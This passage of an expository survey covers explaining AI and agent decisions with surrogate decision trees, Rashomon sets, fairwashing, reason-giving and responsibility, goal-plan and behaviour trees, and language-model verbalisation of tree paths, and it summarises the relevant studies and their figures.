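The program keeps every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has four leaves and gets 8% of cases wrong, for a score of 0.12. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.132. Another four-leaf tree with 9% errors and a five-leaf tree with 8% errors would both qualify. Researchers call the collection a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

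With these values of λ and ε, Xin and colleagues found about 10⁸ trees for Monk2, a small benchmark dataset. For COMPAS, the rearrest dataset, they found 10¹² trees using a lower penalty on leaves and a 15% margin.

They also calculated how much each tree relied on each feature, and recorded the lowest and highest values across the set. For COMPAS, features about prior offences were very important in some of the trees. In a survey about coupons for bars, the features for how often people already visited bars had by far the highest minimum and maximum values, so every good tree relied on them. An engineer can be more confident in a reason that all the good trees share.

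Many of these trees are the same function written in different ways, but removing the duplicates still leaves many alternatives. McTavish and colleagues reduced an average of 24,052 trees to 4,657 with different predictions on a breast tumour dataset, and 666 to 55 on a coupon dataset.

The number of near-optimal trees depends heavily on the data. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) reports one for the Bank dataset, 22 for Adult, 140,517 for Electricity and more than 3.5 million for Jannis. The search took under four seconds for Adult and almost a day for Jannis.

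These trees predict outcomes such as rearrest, whereas a surrogate predicts a system's actions. The same programs can search for surrogates if the system's actions replace the outcomes in the data. The share of errors then measures how often the tree's predictions differ from the system's actions. A deterministic system's actions contain no noise, which may leave fewer rivals, though rivals can exist without noise, as in the example of the siren and the lights. Rivals also matter more for surrogates, because a system either uses a feature or doesn't, and trees that differ on this can't all be right, even though several trees may be reasonable summaries of who gets rearrested.

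### Surrogates chosen to mislead

Anyone who publishes an explanation can choose the most flattering of several rival explanations. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) automated this choice in *Fairwashing* with a program called LaundryML. It produces rule lists, which are equivalent to decision trees with one long path and a leaf at each test.

They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable prediction. LaundryML looks for rule lists that minimise

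(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

A higher β puts more weight on a rule list looking fair and less on it matching the model. The researchers trained random forests on two datasets, one about income and one about reoffending, and generated 50 rule lists for each of 12 settings. Among the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they chose the one that matched the model most closely.

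| Dataset | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the chosen list | Fidelity of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

In the income data, gender was the second most important feature in the forest and the least important in the rule list.

A careful auditor might reject the second list because it gets a quarter of the model's decisions wrong. But a surrogate with high fidelity could also deceive. Suppose women make up a third of the people in the income data. Reducing the gap from 0.13 to 0.058 would then require changing the decisions for 7.2% of the women, or 2.4% of all decisions. In principle, a surrogate could therefore hide more than half of the unfairness and still have 97.6% fidelity.

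Explaining one decision at a time makes deception even easier, because the rule list has to fit only the person who complains and similar people. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. With β at 0.9, they found a rule list for each woman that also rejected her and showed no unfairness among similar people.

Later work suggested that misleading surrogates are harder to detect than they had seemed. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that these surrogates also work for people outside the group used to build them and carry over to other models. They propose calculating the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. A wide range means a company could have picked a surrogate that makes its system look fairer than it is.

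Another check compares fidelity between groups. In the invented case with 97.6% fidelity overall, the surrogate's output matches the model's for every man but for only 92.8% of women. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) states that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference between groups, and that no method can eliminate this kind of manipulation.

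Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether misleading explanations change people's trust in a model. They built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or reoffend, and designed it to use race and gender and ignore past jail terms and missed court dates. The model was a set of readable rules, so the researchers could show it to participants directly. Each of 41 law students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

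| What the student saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Past jail terms and missed court dates | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | included | left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | 97.3% | left out | left out | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | 98.9% | included | included | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | 98.2% | left out | included | 88% |

The students had been told that the explanations showed only correlations. Only about ten people saw each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too large to dismiss. All three explanations had nearly the same fidelity, so the difference in trust came from the features they mentioned. In a follow-up, six other students could ask for further explanations, such as how the model treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

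A surrogate can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin discusses how the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting rearrest. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the linear model may have used race as a stand-in for them.

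### Should the readable model replace the original?

Rudin recommends using a readable model to make high-stakes decisions in the first place. She argues that if a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and users can't trust any of them. Users also have to check two models for mistakes instead of one.

Her main example is a list of three rules for predicting rearrest within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a Florida county, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of these entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

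Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task. She also suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

The 90% argument seems too strong for a surrogate that explains actions after they happen, because a program can compare the tree's action with the system's and withhold the explanation when they differ. Rudin's point about features is harder to answer. The tree with the lights matches the system's action every time, so comparing actions cannot reveal that its reason is wrong.

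The usual reply is that some tasks have no readable model that performs as well. Rudin allows that such tasks may exist, but writes that she has not met one in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance. Her claim that accuracy need not suffer is mostly about data with meaningful features, such as age or number of offences. Control tasks fit the claim less well. On the simulated walking robot, even large trees did far worse than the systems they copied. Refusing to use a surrogate for a robot like that would leave engineers with no readable description of it.

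Even a surrogate that gives the wrong reasons can predict behaviour. An engineer using the tree that tests for lights can correctly predict where the car will stop, as long as ambulances keep using both lights and siren. Outside auditors can't replace a company's model, and often can only send it inputs and record the outputs.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can learn about a model by choosing any inputs and seeing only the predictions. They trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as reversing the effect of a risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, acted as the auditor and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A program the researchers wrote to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24.

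The language model also wrote surrogates, which were sums of simple terms rather than trees. They accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, but had a median of 128 terms, too many to grasp quickly. Many of the other problems the language model reported were tiny effects, and 60% of all checkable reports failed the researchers' test. The study is good evidence that auditors can expose errors from outside. It is weaker evidence for small surrogates, because the auditor could find the flaws by querying the model directly.

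If a surrogate is accurate enough, one could discard the original and use the surrogate instead. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes a readable stand-in for a model that assigns medical codes, and mentions that Rudin might prefer this approach. But high fidelity doesn't guarantee a good replacement. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched neural networks but predicted the true values less well, and some did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small part of the network's behaviour that a surrogate misses may be what makes the network better, so anyone who wants a readable replacement should also try training one directly on the data.

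### Finding out which feature the system uses

The most direct way to tell whether the network stops for the siren or the lights is to intervene, which means changing one feature while keeping the others fixed. An engineer can take the 50 recorded stops, remove the lights from the input and run both models again. Although the two models matched on every recorded action, in all 50 cases the tree now outputs "go" and the network still outputs "stop".

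In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for language models, using other language models as the surrogates instead of trees. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. For each pair of models, the researchers compared how strongly each favoured "yes" and how much removing a sentence changed that preference. They measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median r² was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences.

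Part of the agreement on answers came from both models getting the question right. For one pair, r² was 0.66 overall but 0.42 and 0.35 when the researchers split the questions by correct answer. They also compared attention, a record of how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. Attention patterns were very similar across models whose internals were available, with a median similarity of 0.904, but they accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the effects of removing sentences. Comparing attention patterns therefore can't replace an intervention such as removing sentences.

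Interventions require access to the system or to a copy that accepts altered inputs. They can also create situations unlike any the system has met. If a video is badly edited to show an ambulance with lights and no siren, a network may react to the editing rather than to the missing siren. Changing one feature at a time also misses reasons that are each sufficient alone, as it did in Johnson's method for the fighter pilot.

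Testing on data from somewhere else avoids artificial inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared language models with versions in which some parts had been simplified. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data, but less so on unfamiliar data, such as programming languages absent from training. They often made the originals look worse at handling new cases than they were. For the car, recordings from a city where ambulances turn off their sirens at night would expose the wrong tree. Recordings from a city where ambulances always use both lights and sirens would give 100% fidelity again, so a good result means little unless the new data include cases where one feature appears without the other.

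The engineer can compare several trees using only the original records. If some near-optimal trees test the siren and others test the lights, the records aren't enough to show which one the system uses. If every near-optimal tree tests the same feature, that is better evidence that the system uses it, though the system might instead use something that nobody recorded.

Retraining a tree a few times is not enough for this comparison. Xin and colleagues ran a standard sampling method on Monk2 for 46 seconds and found 488 different trees, while the full set contains 10⁸. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a search that lists near-optimal trees in order, starting with the best. It can stop at any time, which suits an engineer who needs only the best few hundred.

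The comparison is most useful for choosing interventions. Rival trees predict different actions for some inputs, and running the system on those inputs rules out the trees that predict the wrong action. With three pairs of features like the siren and the lights, three well-chosen inputs can reduce eight candidate trees to one.

One can also ask a language model for its reasons, but the answer needs checking too. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in safety and three other qualities. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The quality the language model named matched the one that mattered most in the statistical model in only 61% of cases. Neither account is known to be correct, so the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong.

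In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty by training 720 small language models to follow randomly generated decision trees with one to four tests per path, so they knew each model's real rule. Some models also learned to state their real rule, some learned to state a false rule based on unrelated features, and the rest learned no explanation. Another language model then saw ten decisions from each model and had to predict that model's other decisions.

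Asking for the rules worked at least as well as any method for inspecting the network when the stated rules were true. When they were false or missing, the best methods estimated how strongly each input feature affected the output inside the network, and they raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular methods did not reliably improve it. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the trained networks store their rules as trees. An auditor who recovers every feature and threshold therefore knows what the decisions depend on, but the network may compute them very differently from a series of tests.

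## When do the conditions on a path justify the action?

Suppose an engineer has removed the siren from recorded approaches and confirmed that the car stops because of it. The path through the tree now gives the car's real reason, but a passenger may still ask whether the car was right to stop. A full answer to that question has three parts:

| Part of the answer | At the crossing |
|---|---|
| The condition that triggered the action | An emergency vehicle was approaching. |
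| The goal that the action served | Stopping left the road clear for it. |
| The norm or value that makes the action right | Drivers must give way to emergency vehicles, because a delay could cost a life. |

A path contains only the condition. When the case is familiar, people rarely notice that the other two parts are missing, because they already know the reason for the action, such as why cars give way to ambulances.

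The same path can lead to a justified stop or an unjustified one. If the car stops in the only lane the ambulance could use, the condition on the path is still true, but stopping defeats the goal. An action can also serve its goal but break a norm. For example, a company might design its cars to give way to expensive cars because collisions with them cost more. The path "expensive car approaching" would be accurate, and stopping would keep repair bills low, but no acceptable traffic rule gives expensive cars priority.

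The conditions on a path justify an action only if they are true, the action serves a legitimate goal under those conditions, and no norm rules it out. The tree alone can't show whether the last two requirements are met.

### Why responsibility calls for reasons

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) connects this problem to blame. In its example, a manager called Herbert rejects a job application from April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. April can fairly blame Herbert, but if a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reasons, there may be nobody she can blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

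Tracing the path that led to April's rejection identifies the part of the system that caused it. This doesn't close the gap, because nobody can sensibly resent a threshold or demand an apology from it. Baum and colleagues give two arguments for making sure that a person can be blamed. Someone who expects blame for a bad decision has a motive to take care. Justice also seems to require it, because April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, was harmed by a system that people built and used.

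It is often hard to justify blaming the developers. Many people contribute to such a system, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this ranking. They may even have built the least biased system possible, which still fails in rare cases. Baum and colleagues therefore want the system only to recommend, and a person to make the final decision, in many high-stakes cases.

But that person must also know enough, which philosophers call the epistemic condition. People are directly responsible for an action only if they are, or could be, aware of what they are doing, its likely consequences, its moral significance or their alternatives. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour through an unforeseeable fault does not meet this condition. If Herbert sees only that April came last, he may be responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her.

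Baum and colleagues conclude that Herbert needs an explanation of the recommendation, and that explanations in terms of reasons suit this purpose especially well. Their main concern is disagreement between the person and the system. Suppose the system ranks April low because she left her last job after three months, and Herbert knows that her employer went bankrupt. He needs to see the path to connect the bankruptcy with her ranking, and he also needs to know the system's goal. If the goal is to predict who will stay, the bankruptcy makes the short job irrelevant, but if the goal is to find someone with long experience, the short job still counts against her.

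The argument fits hiring better than driving, because a car at a crossing has no time to explain a decision to a person and wait for approval. Baum and colleagues accept that a responsibility gap may be tolerable in driving if self-driving cars turn out to be clearly safer than human drivers.

### Adding a goal and a later action

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* presents a way to add goals to a path. An earlier method from the same group explained actions with a causal model of the environment. As the researchers point out, such a model can show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. A path through a surrogate tree has the opposite weakness, so they combined the two:

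1. Trace the path to the action through the surrogate tree.
2. Find the action's causal chain, which consists of the variables that the action changes, directly or through other variables, and ends in a reward.
3. Keep only the path conditions whose variables lie on that chain between the action and the reward.
4. Add the reward as the goal.
5. Add the later action that this one makes possible, if it belongs to the same chain.

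(The paper applies the third step inconsistently. For one StarCraft II action, the main text keeps the number of barracks, while the worked example keeps the number of allied units.)

Suppose a delivery robot drives to a charger, and the decision tree path behind that action has two conditions, that the battery is under 30% and that the corridor lights are off. Charging raises the battery level, which lets the robot deliver more parcels. Only the battery condition is part of this causal chain, so the explanation leaves out the lights. The explanation is therefore that the robot is charging because its battery is under 30%, so that it can carry a parcel to the fifth floor, which serves its goal of delivering more parcels.

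Dropping the condition about the lights helps if the surrogate learned it from a coincidence, perhaps because the robot usually charges at night. But if the robot waits for darkness before it charges, the filter removes the evidence of a fault. It keeps the conditions that make the action look sensible, so it can make a badly chosen action seem justified. Anyone checking the robot for errors should see the unfiltered path too.

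The rule can also remove a good reason. Stopping at the crossing has no effect on whether an ambulance is coming, so "emergency vehicle" is not on the causal chain from stopping to a reward. Applied strictly, the rule would remove the condition that justifies the stop. It works better for conditions that the agent can change, such as a battery level or the number of buildings in a game.

The method also needs more knowledge than a path does. The researchers drew the causal graph for each task by hand, and they acknowledge that this may be infeasible in larger domains. A neural network trained on the agent's past runs predicts the later action based on what usually follows. If the prediction were wrong, the explanation would attribute a purpose to the robot that it doesn't have.

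### Does knowing the next action help?

The researchers included the later action because people mention later actions in their own explanations. They showed 30 participants an agent playing StarCraft II and collected 240 explanations of its behaviour. References to a future action were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and the features of the situation. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which one event enables a second and the second causes a third. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes an accident.

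A second study tested the finished method with 90 people. Each person saw three tasks: one without explanations, one with explanations from the earlier causal method, and one with the new "distal" explanations. The combinations varied so that 30 people saw each version of each task. Participants then answered four questions about new situations. In two tasks, they predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they worked with the agent and chose which of their own actions would help it most.

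| Task | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rescue a missing unit | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Build something together | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The figures are shares of correct answers. (One row of the published table gives 0.50 for causal explanations in the attack task, but the test statistics match 0.53.) Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three tasks. They did significantly better than causal explanations only in the joint task, where they scored 0.81 and causal explanations scored 0.50.

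Participants' ratings followed a similar pattern. In the joint task, distal explanations received the top score for understanding in 42% of ratings, compared with 19% for causal explanations. In the rescue task, the figures were 35% and 37%.

The researchers leave open why the joint task benefited so much. A likely reason is that a partner who knows what the agent plans to do next can prepare for it, whereas an observer only has to guess the current move. A car might help other drivers in the same way by signaling before it turns. However, the study measured whether people understood the agent, and someone can predict an agent perfectly while thinking it acts badly.

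### Trees that contain the goals

The designers of some agents write the goals into the program, so nobody has to reconstruct them. A goal-plan tree starts with a goal and breaks it down into smaller goals and finally actions. Some goals require all the steps below them, while others let the agent choose one option. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses such trees to explain the agents' actions. Its example is an agent that wants coffee:

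```
Get coffee (choose one)
├── from the kitchen       [a staff card is available]
│     1. get a staff card (choose one)
│          ├── take own card           [has own card]
│          └── take colleague's card   [colleague is available]
│     2. go to the kitchen
│     3. get the coffee
├── from Ann's office      [Ann is there]
└── from the shop          [has money]
```

Suppose Ann is out, but all the other conditions hold. The agent takes its own card, and somebody asks why. The full explanation has six reasons of three kinds:

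| Kind of reason | Reasons for taking its own card |
|---|---|
| Goal | The agent wants coffee from the kitchen. |
| Beliefs | It has its own card. A staff card is available. Ann is not in her office. |
| Preferences | It prefers its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. |

A decision tree with the same tests could supply the agent's beliefs but not its goal or preferences. If the question is "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two reasons remain: the agent has its own card and prefers to use it. The goal doesn't explain this choice because either card would have achieved it.

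Michael Winikoff, who developed this method, measured how much it shortened explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length as full explanations grew beyond ten reasons.

A preference comes closer to a value than anything on a decision-tree path, but it only records how the program ranks the options. An agent might truthfully report that it prefers a colleague's card because using it saves a walk, and the colleague could still object. The method also requires an agent that runs on a goal-plan tree, so it can't explain a neural network unless someone first attributes goals to the network's behaviour.

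### When an explanation is worse than none

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people. After removing careless or inconsistent responses, he analysed 104 of 161. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation for all six scenarios.

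Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in scenarios 1 and 2 and the full one in scenarios 3 and 4, but had no significant preference in the last two scenarios. The groups that received explanations did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

The wording of the scenarios helps to explain the split. In scenario 2, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation is that it has no mixer, and the full one adds its obvious goals of making pancake mix and pancakes. In scenario 3, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation, "I have a spatula", explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake. Winikoff suggests that participants weren't thinking of tossing it, so they wanted to be told that the first side was ready.

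Scenario 4 shows the same problem more clearly. The drone has accepted a request to guide a rescue worker, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it flew towards the station instead of charging because it wasn't there yet. That is true, but it leaves out the low battery.

Participants did not always prefer contrastive explanations, but those who received them trusted both systems more than those who received full explanations. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. The group without explanations fell in between, at 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

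Participants also said whether they thought the system had done what it should, which is close to asking whether the action was justified. In scenarios 1 and 2, people were more confident after contrastive explanations than after full ones. In scenarios 3 and 4, people who received a full explanation were significantly less confident than people who received none.

Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce confidence. Length can't be the whole cause, because the full explanations in scenarios 3 and 4 had only four reasons each, fewer than in scenarios 5 and 6, where no such difference appeared. The explanation in scenario 4 may have left out something important, since it mentions the low battery but not why charging comes before helping a rescue worker who is waiting. People who got no explanation may have assumed there was a good reason to charge first.

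Errors in the explanations may also have affected the results for the drone. In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone's task is to deliver supplies, but the full explanations describe its task as guiding the rescue worker. These errors can't explain the lower trust in the pancake robot.

More trust is only good if the system is trustworthy. All six scenarios showed reasonable behaviour, so the study didn't test whether either kind of explanation helps people recognise an unjustified action. Testing that would require a scenario in which a drone abandons someone without good reason and then explains its action.

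### Looking back with behaviour trees

A path describes one moment. If a car stops because it would need 4.5 seconds to clear the crossing, a passenger may want to know why it was so slow. The reason may be something the car did earlier.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, answer such questions for robots controlled by behaviour trees. A behaviour tree sends a signal, called a tick, from its root to the nodes below at regular intervals. Its leaves check conditions or carry out actions, and each reports success, failure or that it is still running. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails or is still running. A fallback node runs its children in order until one succeeds or is still running.

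The tree shows which step comes next, but not how an action changes the situation for later steps. Love and colleagues add a causal model with variables for whether each node ran, what it returned and which action it selected. It also has separate copies of each feature of the situation for different points in time. A memory records what happened. To explain a decision, a program changes one variable in the model, recalculates everything that depends on it and checks whether the decision changes. If no single change alters the decision, the program tries pairs, then larger sets.

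In the main example, a robot gives a user a memory exercise. A caregiver asks why the robot ended the task instead of repeating the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower.

The caregiver can then ask about that reason, and the program continues its search into earlier ticks. At the crossing, the first answer might be that the car would have gone if its clearing time had been under 3 seconds. If the passenger asks why the clearing time was longer, the program might find that the car had braked for a cyclist one tick earlier, which a decision-tree path would not show because it ends at the clearing time.

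The method requires a model of how the features affect one another, and a list of what each leaf reads, changes and can choose. If the engineer forgets that braking increases the clearing time, the program can't find the cyclist. The method also assumes that the robot and its surroundings are deterministic.

Love and colleagues tested the program by changing one feature at the start of a run, finding the first difference in the robot's behaviour and having the program explain that difference. With randomly generated trees, 687 of 1,800 changes affected the behaviour, and the program identified the changed feature in all 687 cases. In the simulated memory exercise, it did so in all 196 runs where behaviour changed, taking about half a second on average.

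These results show that the search works if the causal model is right, but not how well it works if an engineer has made mistakes in the model, since the simulated situations followed the model's own rules. The program also returned almost ten explanations per question in the memory exercise, sometimes as many as 37. A caregiver would need help to choose among them. Love and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on people.

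Two language models given the same information found the changed feature in 6% to 53% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Both were small enough to fit on a single graphics card, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest models available now.

Following causes backwards can show how the car came to be slow, and perhaps who should have prevented it, but a program has to look ahead to show what the car achieved by stopping.

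### Looking ahead with SPOT

In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) build a tree of what might happen next. Their method, SPOT (Sampling Policy Observation Tree), is unrelated to the tree-learning program of the same name by Xiong and colleagues. The tree's branches are possible actions and its nodes are the situations that follow, so it contains no tests on features.

The program starts from the current situation and samples the agent's policy many times. If the policy gives one action a probability of 90%, about 90 of 100 samples will be that action. For each action that appears at least once, a simulator calculates the next situation, and the program repeats the procedure from there.

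Gozlan and Goldman tried this on a simulated traffic light with four signal phases. They used 100 samples per node and looked three decisions ahead. The agent decides every 5 seconds, so the tree covers about 15 seconds. Each decision has four possible phases, so the tree has at most 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 nodes below the root.

The program compares the most likely future with one that begins with the agent's second choice. It looks at trends in waiting times, queues and the agent's own estimates of future reward, and ignores those that are weak or unclear. Each remaining difference counts as a vote for one of the two futures. Based on the total, the program advises a human operator to TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE.

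This is closer to a justification than a path is, because it compares what the action and an alternative would each lead to. The comparison can also favor the alternative over the agent's choice. In the published example, a vehicle breaks down and blocks a lane beyond the range of the sensors. The agent strongly prefers one phase, but the program advises the operator to intervene because another phase would reduce waiting. At a later decision during the same blockage, the program advises the operator to trust the agent.

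The example is less impressive than it appears, because the useful information probably comes from the simulator, which contains the broken-down vehicle and can calculate the delays it causes. The vehicle is also invisible in the tree's own observations, and the lane looks almost empty at every node. An operator at a real junction would have a simulator without the unseen vehicle, so its forecasts would miss the blockage.

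Gozlan and Goldman show only these two decisions in detail. They don't report whether following the advice reduced waiting, or how often the program gives false alarms when the road is clear. They plan to test it with operators. Part of the evidence comes from the agent's own estimates of future reward, so if those estimates are wrong, the check may be wrong in the same way.

Even a perfect forecast would show only how the action affects the agent's reward, which here is the change in total waiting time. An ambulance in the queue counts the same as any other vehicle. To get advice that gives the ambulance right of way, a designer would have to change the reward or the scoring. Adding the traffic rule to the explanation, as Schwammberger and Klös do for their crossing, would let the operator check the program's recommendation against the rule but would not change the recommendation.

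## How are paths put into words, and do the explanations help people?

A path through the crossing tree is a list of conditions, but most passengers would rather hear a sentence. Suppose the car finds no path conflict, detects an emergency vehicle and stops. A program could present that path in at least three ways (the language model's text is invented):

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Raw conditions | path conflict = no; emergency vehicle = yes → STOP |
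| Template | The car stopped because there was no path conflict and an emergency vehicle was approaching. |
| Language model | The car stopped to let an ambulance pass. Its path was clear, so it would otherwise have gone. |

A template is a fixed sentence with gaps that the program fills with the action and its conditions. The completed sentence adds nothing to the path, but it repeats the puzzling condition about the path conflict. If the program removes redundant conditions first, the same template gives "The car stopped because an emergency vehicle was approaching."

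The language model's text reads best, but the path doesn't support three of its claims. The vehicle could be a fire engine rather than an ambulance. The path contains no goal, so "to let an ambulance pass" comes from the model's general knowledge of traffic. The car might not have gone even without that vehicle there, because it never compared priorities and another car may have had a higher one. The first two claims are probably harmless to a passenger, but the third could lead an engineer to look in the wrong place.

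Chiyah Garcia and colleagues chose templates for their underwater vehicles because their customers, such as the military and energy companies, didn't want the wording to vary.

### From vehicle data to a sentence

*Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) describes an early pipeline for putting the paths of a learned tree into words. A program records an underwater vehicle's states and behaviours and fits a surrogate tree to them. During a mission, it traces the path for the current state and reduces it to a "concept set" of behaviour, cause and time, which a text generator turns into a sentence. For example, if the vehicle meets an obstacle on its way to a waypoint, the set is (obstacle avoidance, obstacle found, time). The researchers had tried the pipeline only in simulation.

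Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, later tested it with two boats on the Charles River in Boston. They trained a tree with at most 15 leaves on data from ten simulated missions. The tree correctly predicted the vehicle's behaviour about 90% of the time in simulation and in 99% of 1,331 states recorded on the river. The river trial was easier in one respect, because the boats never had to hold their position, a behaviour the tree had sometimes confused with others.

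One of the four published explanations is false. The boat had already begun its survey, but a variable that recorded its progress led the tree to predict the wrong behaviour, which the program then explained in a grammatical sentence. The program could have withheld this explanation if it had compared the tree's prediction with the boat's actual behaviour.

Also, the pipeline takes its reasons from each feature's SHAP score, not directly from the path, so that it can work with neural networks too. For the false explanation, the tree had tested three features, but SHAP credited only one.

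### Giving the path to a language model

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the template with a language model. The method uses DAgger to train a tree that imitates the agent. When someone asks about an action, a program traces the tree's path for the state in which the agent took it, writes each condition on the path as a short sentence and adds these sentences to the language model's prompt. The prompt also describes the task and includes three example explanations by a human expert.

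Their main test was a simulated search and rescue mission in 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, and a medic rescues victims who may be under it. The researchers programmed these agents to follow one of three strategies:

- Search: explore every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone.
- Rescue: clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they are found.
- Fixed: walk a set route and ignore everything else.

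They therefore knew the true reason for each action, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

The paths can be very long. One example in the prompt has 32 conditions, most of which list rooms that don't contain rubble or that the engineer isn't in. The expert concluded from this list that the engineer was moving east to clear rubble two rooms away, whereas a template would have given the reader all 32 conditions.

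Zhang and colleagues compared the path with two alternatives. One prompt contained samples of the agent's states and actions instead of a path, and the other contained only the current situation and the action. An expert checked by hand whether GPT-4's explanations identified the agent's strategy, using 20 samples for each kind of situation under Search and Rescue. GPT-4 also had to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation.

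| Strategy and situation | Strategy identified: path / samples / neither | Next action predicted: path / samples / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal | 70% / 75% / 25% | 80% / 65% / 55% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 100% / 75% / 90% | 40% / 75% / 65% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% / 60% / 70% | 85% / 80% / 80% |
| Search, distant goal | 90% / 40% / 20% | 95% / 60% / 65% |
| Search, goal one step away | 100% / 70% / 40% | 80% / 45% / 50% |
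| Search, ambiguous | 90% / 0% / 0% | 90% / 5% / 30% |
| Fixed | 80% / 5% / 0% | 40% / 65% / 35% |

In the ambiguous situations, Search and Rescue lead to the same action now but different actions next. Without a path, GPT-4's answers were based on the assumption that an agent on a rescue mission was trying to rescue people, which was often right for Rescue agents but always wrong for Search agents. Including the path corrected this because a Search agent's path mostly tests whether rooms have been explored. This is the best evidence that a path is useful to a language model, since people are most likely to need an explanation when an agent does something unexpected.

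The path was less useful for details. For Search agents with a distant goal, GPT-4 named the right room in only 25% of cases. When the goal was one step away, it named the right room in 70% of cases with the path, compared with 95% with samples and 90% with neither. (Zhang and colleagues write that the path was more accurate everywhere except for distant goals under Rescue, but this is another exception.)

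The path also helped little in predicting the next action when a Rescue agent was about to reach its goal. It contains the conditions for the current action, which may not show where the agent will go once it has cleared the rubble. For Fixed agents, samples led to better predictions than the path, although GPT-4 almost never identified the strategy from them. It extended the agents' pattern of moving north and south.

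A larger comparison covered four language models and added Pacman and a task where an agent looks for a red ball. GPT-4o ranked the explanations against the known facts. Explanations based on paths ranked first most often on nearly every measure. One exception was correctness in Pacman, where GPT-4's explanations ranked first in 40% of samples when it had neither aid and in 32% when it had the path.

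Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Giving GPT-4 the path greatly reduced hallucinations in every category. Giving it samples of the agent's behaviour sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no information about that behaviour, apparently because GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had less information. Fewer hallucinations did not reliably mean better predictions of the next action.

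*VERBA* (2025) asked language models to describe how classifiers differ. Giving the language models information about the classifiers' internal structure helped most when the classifiers were decision trees, whose rules a language model can read directly.

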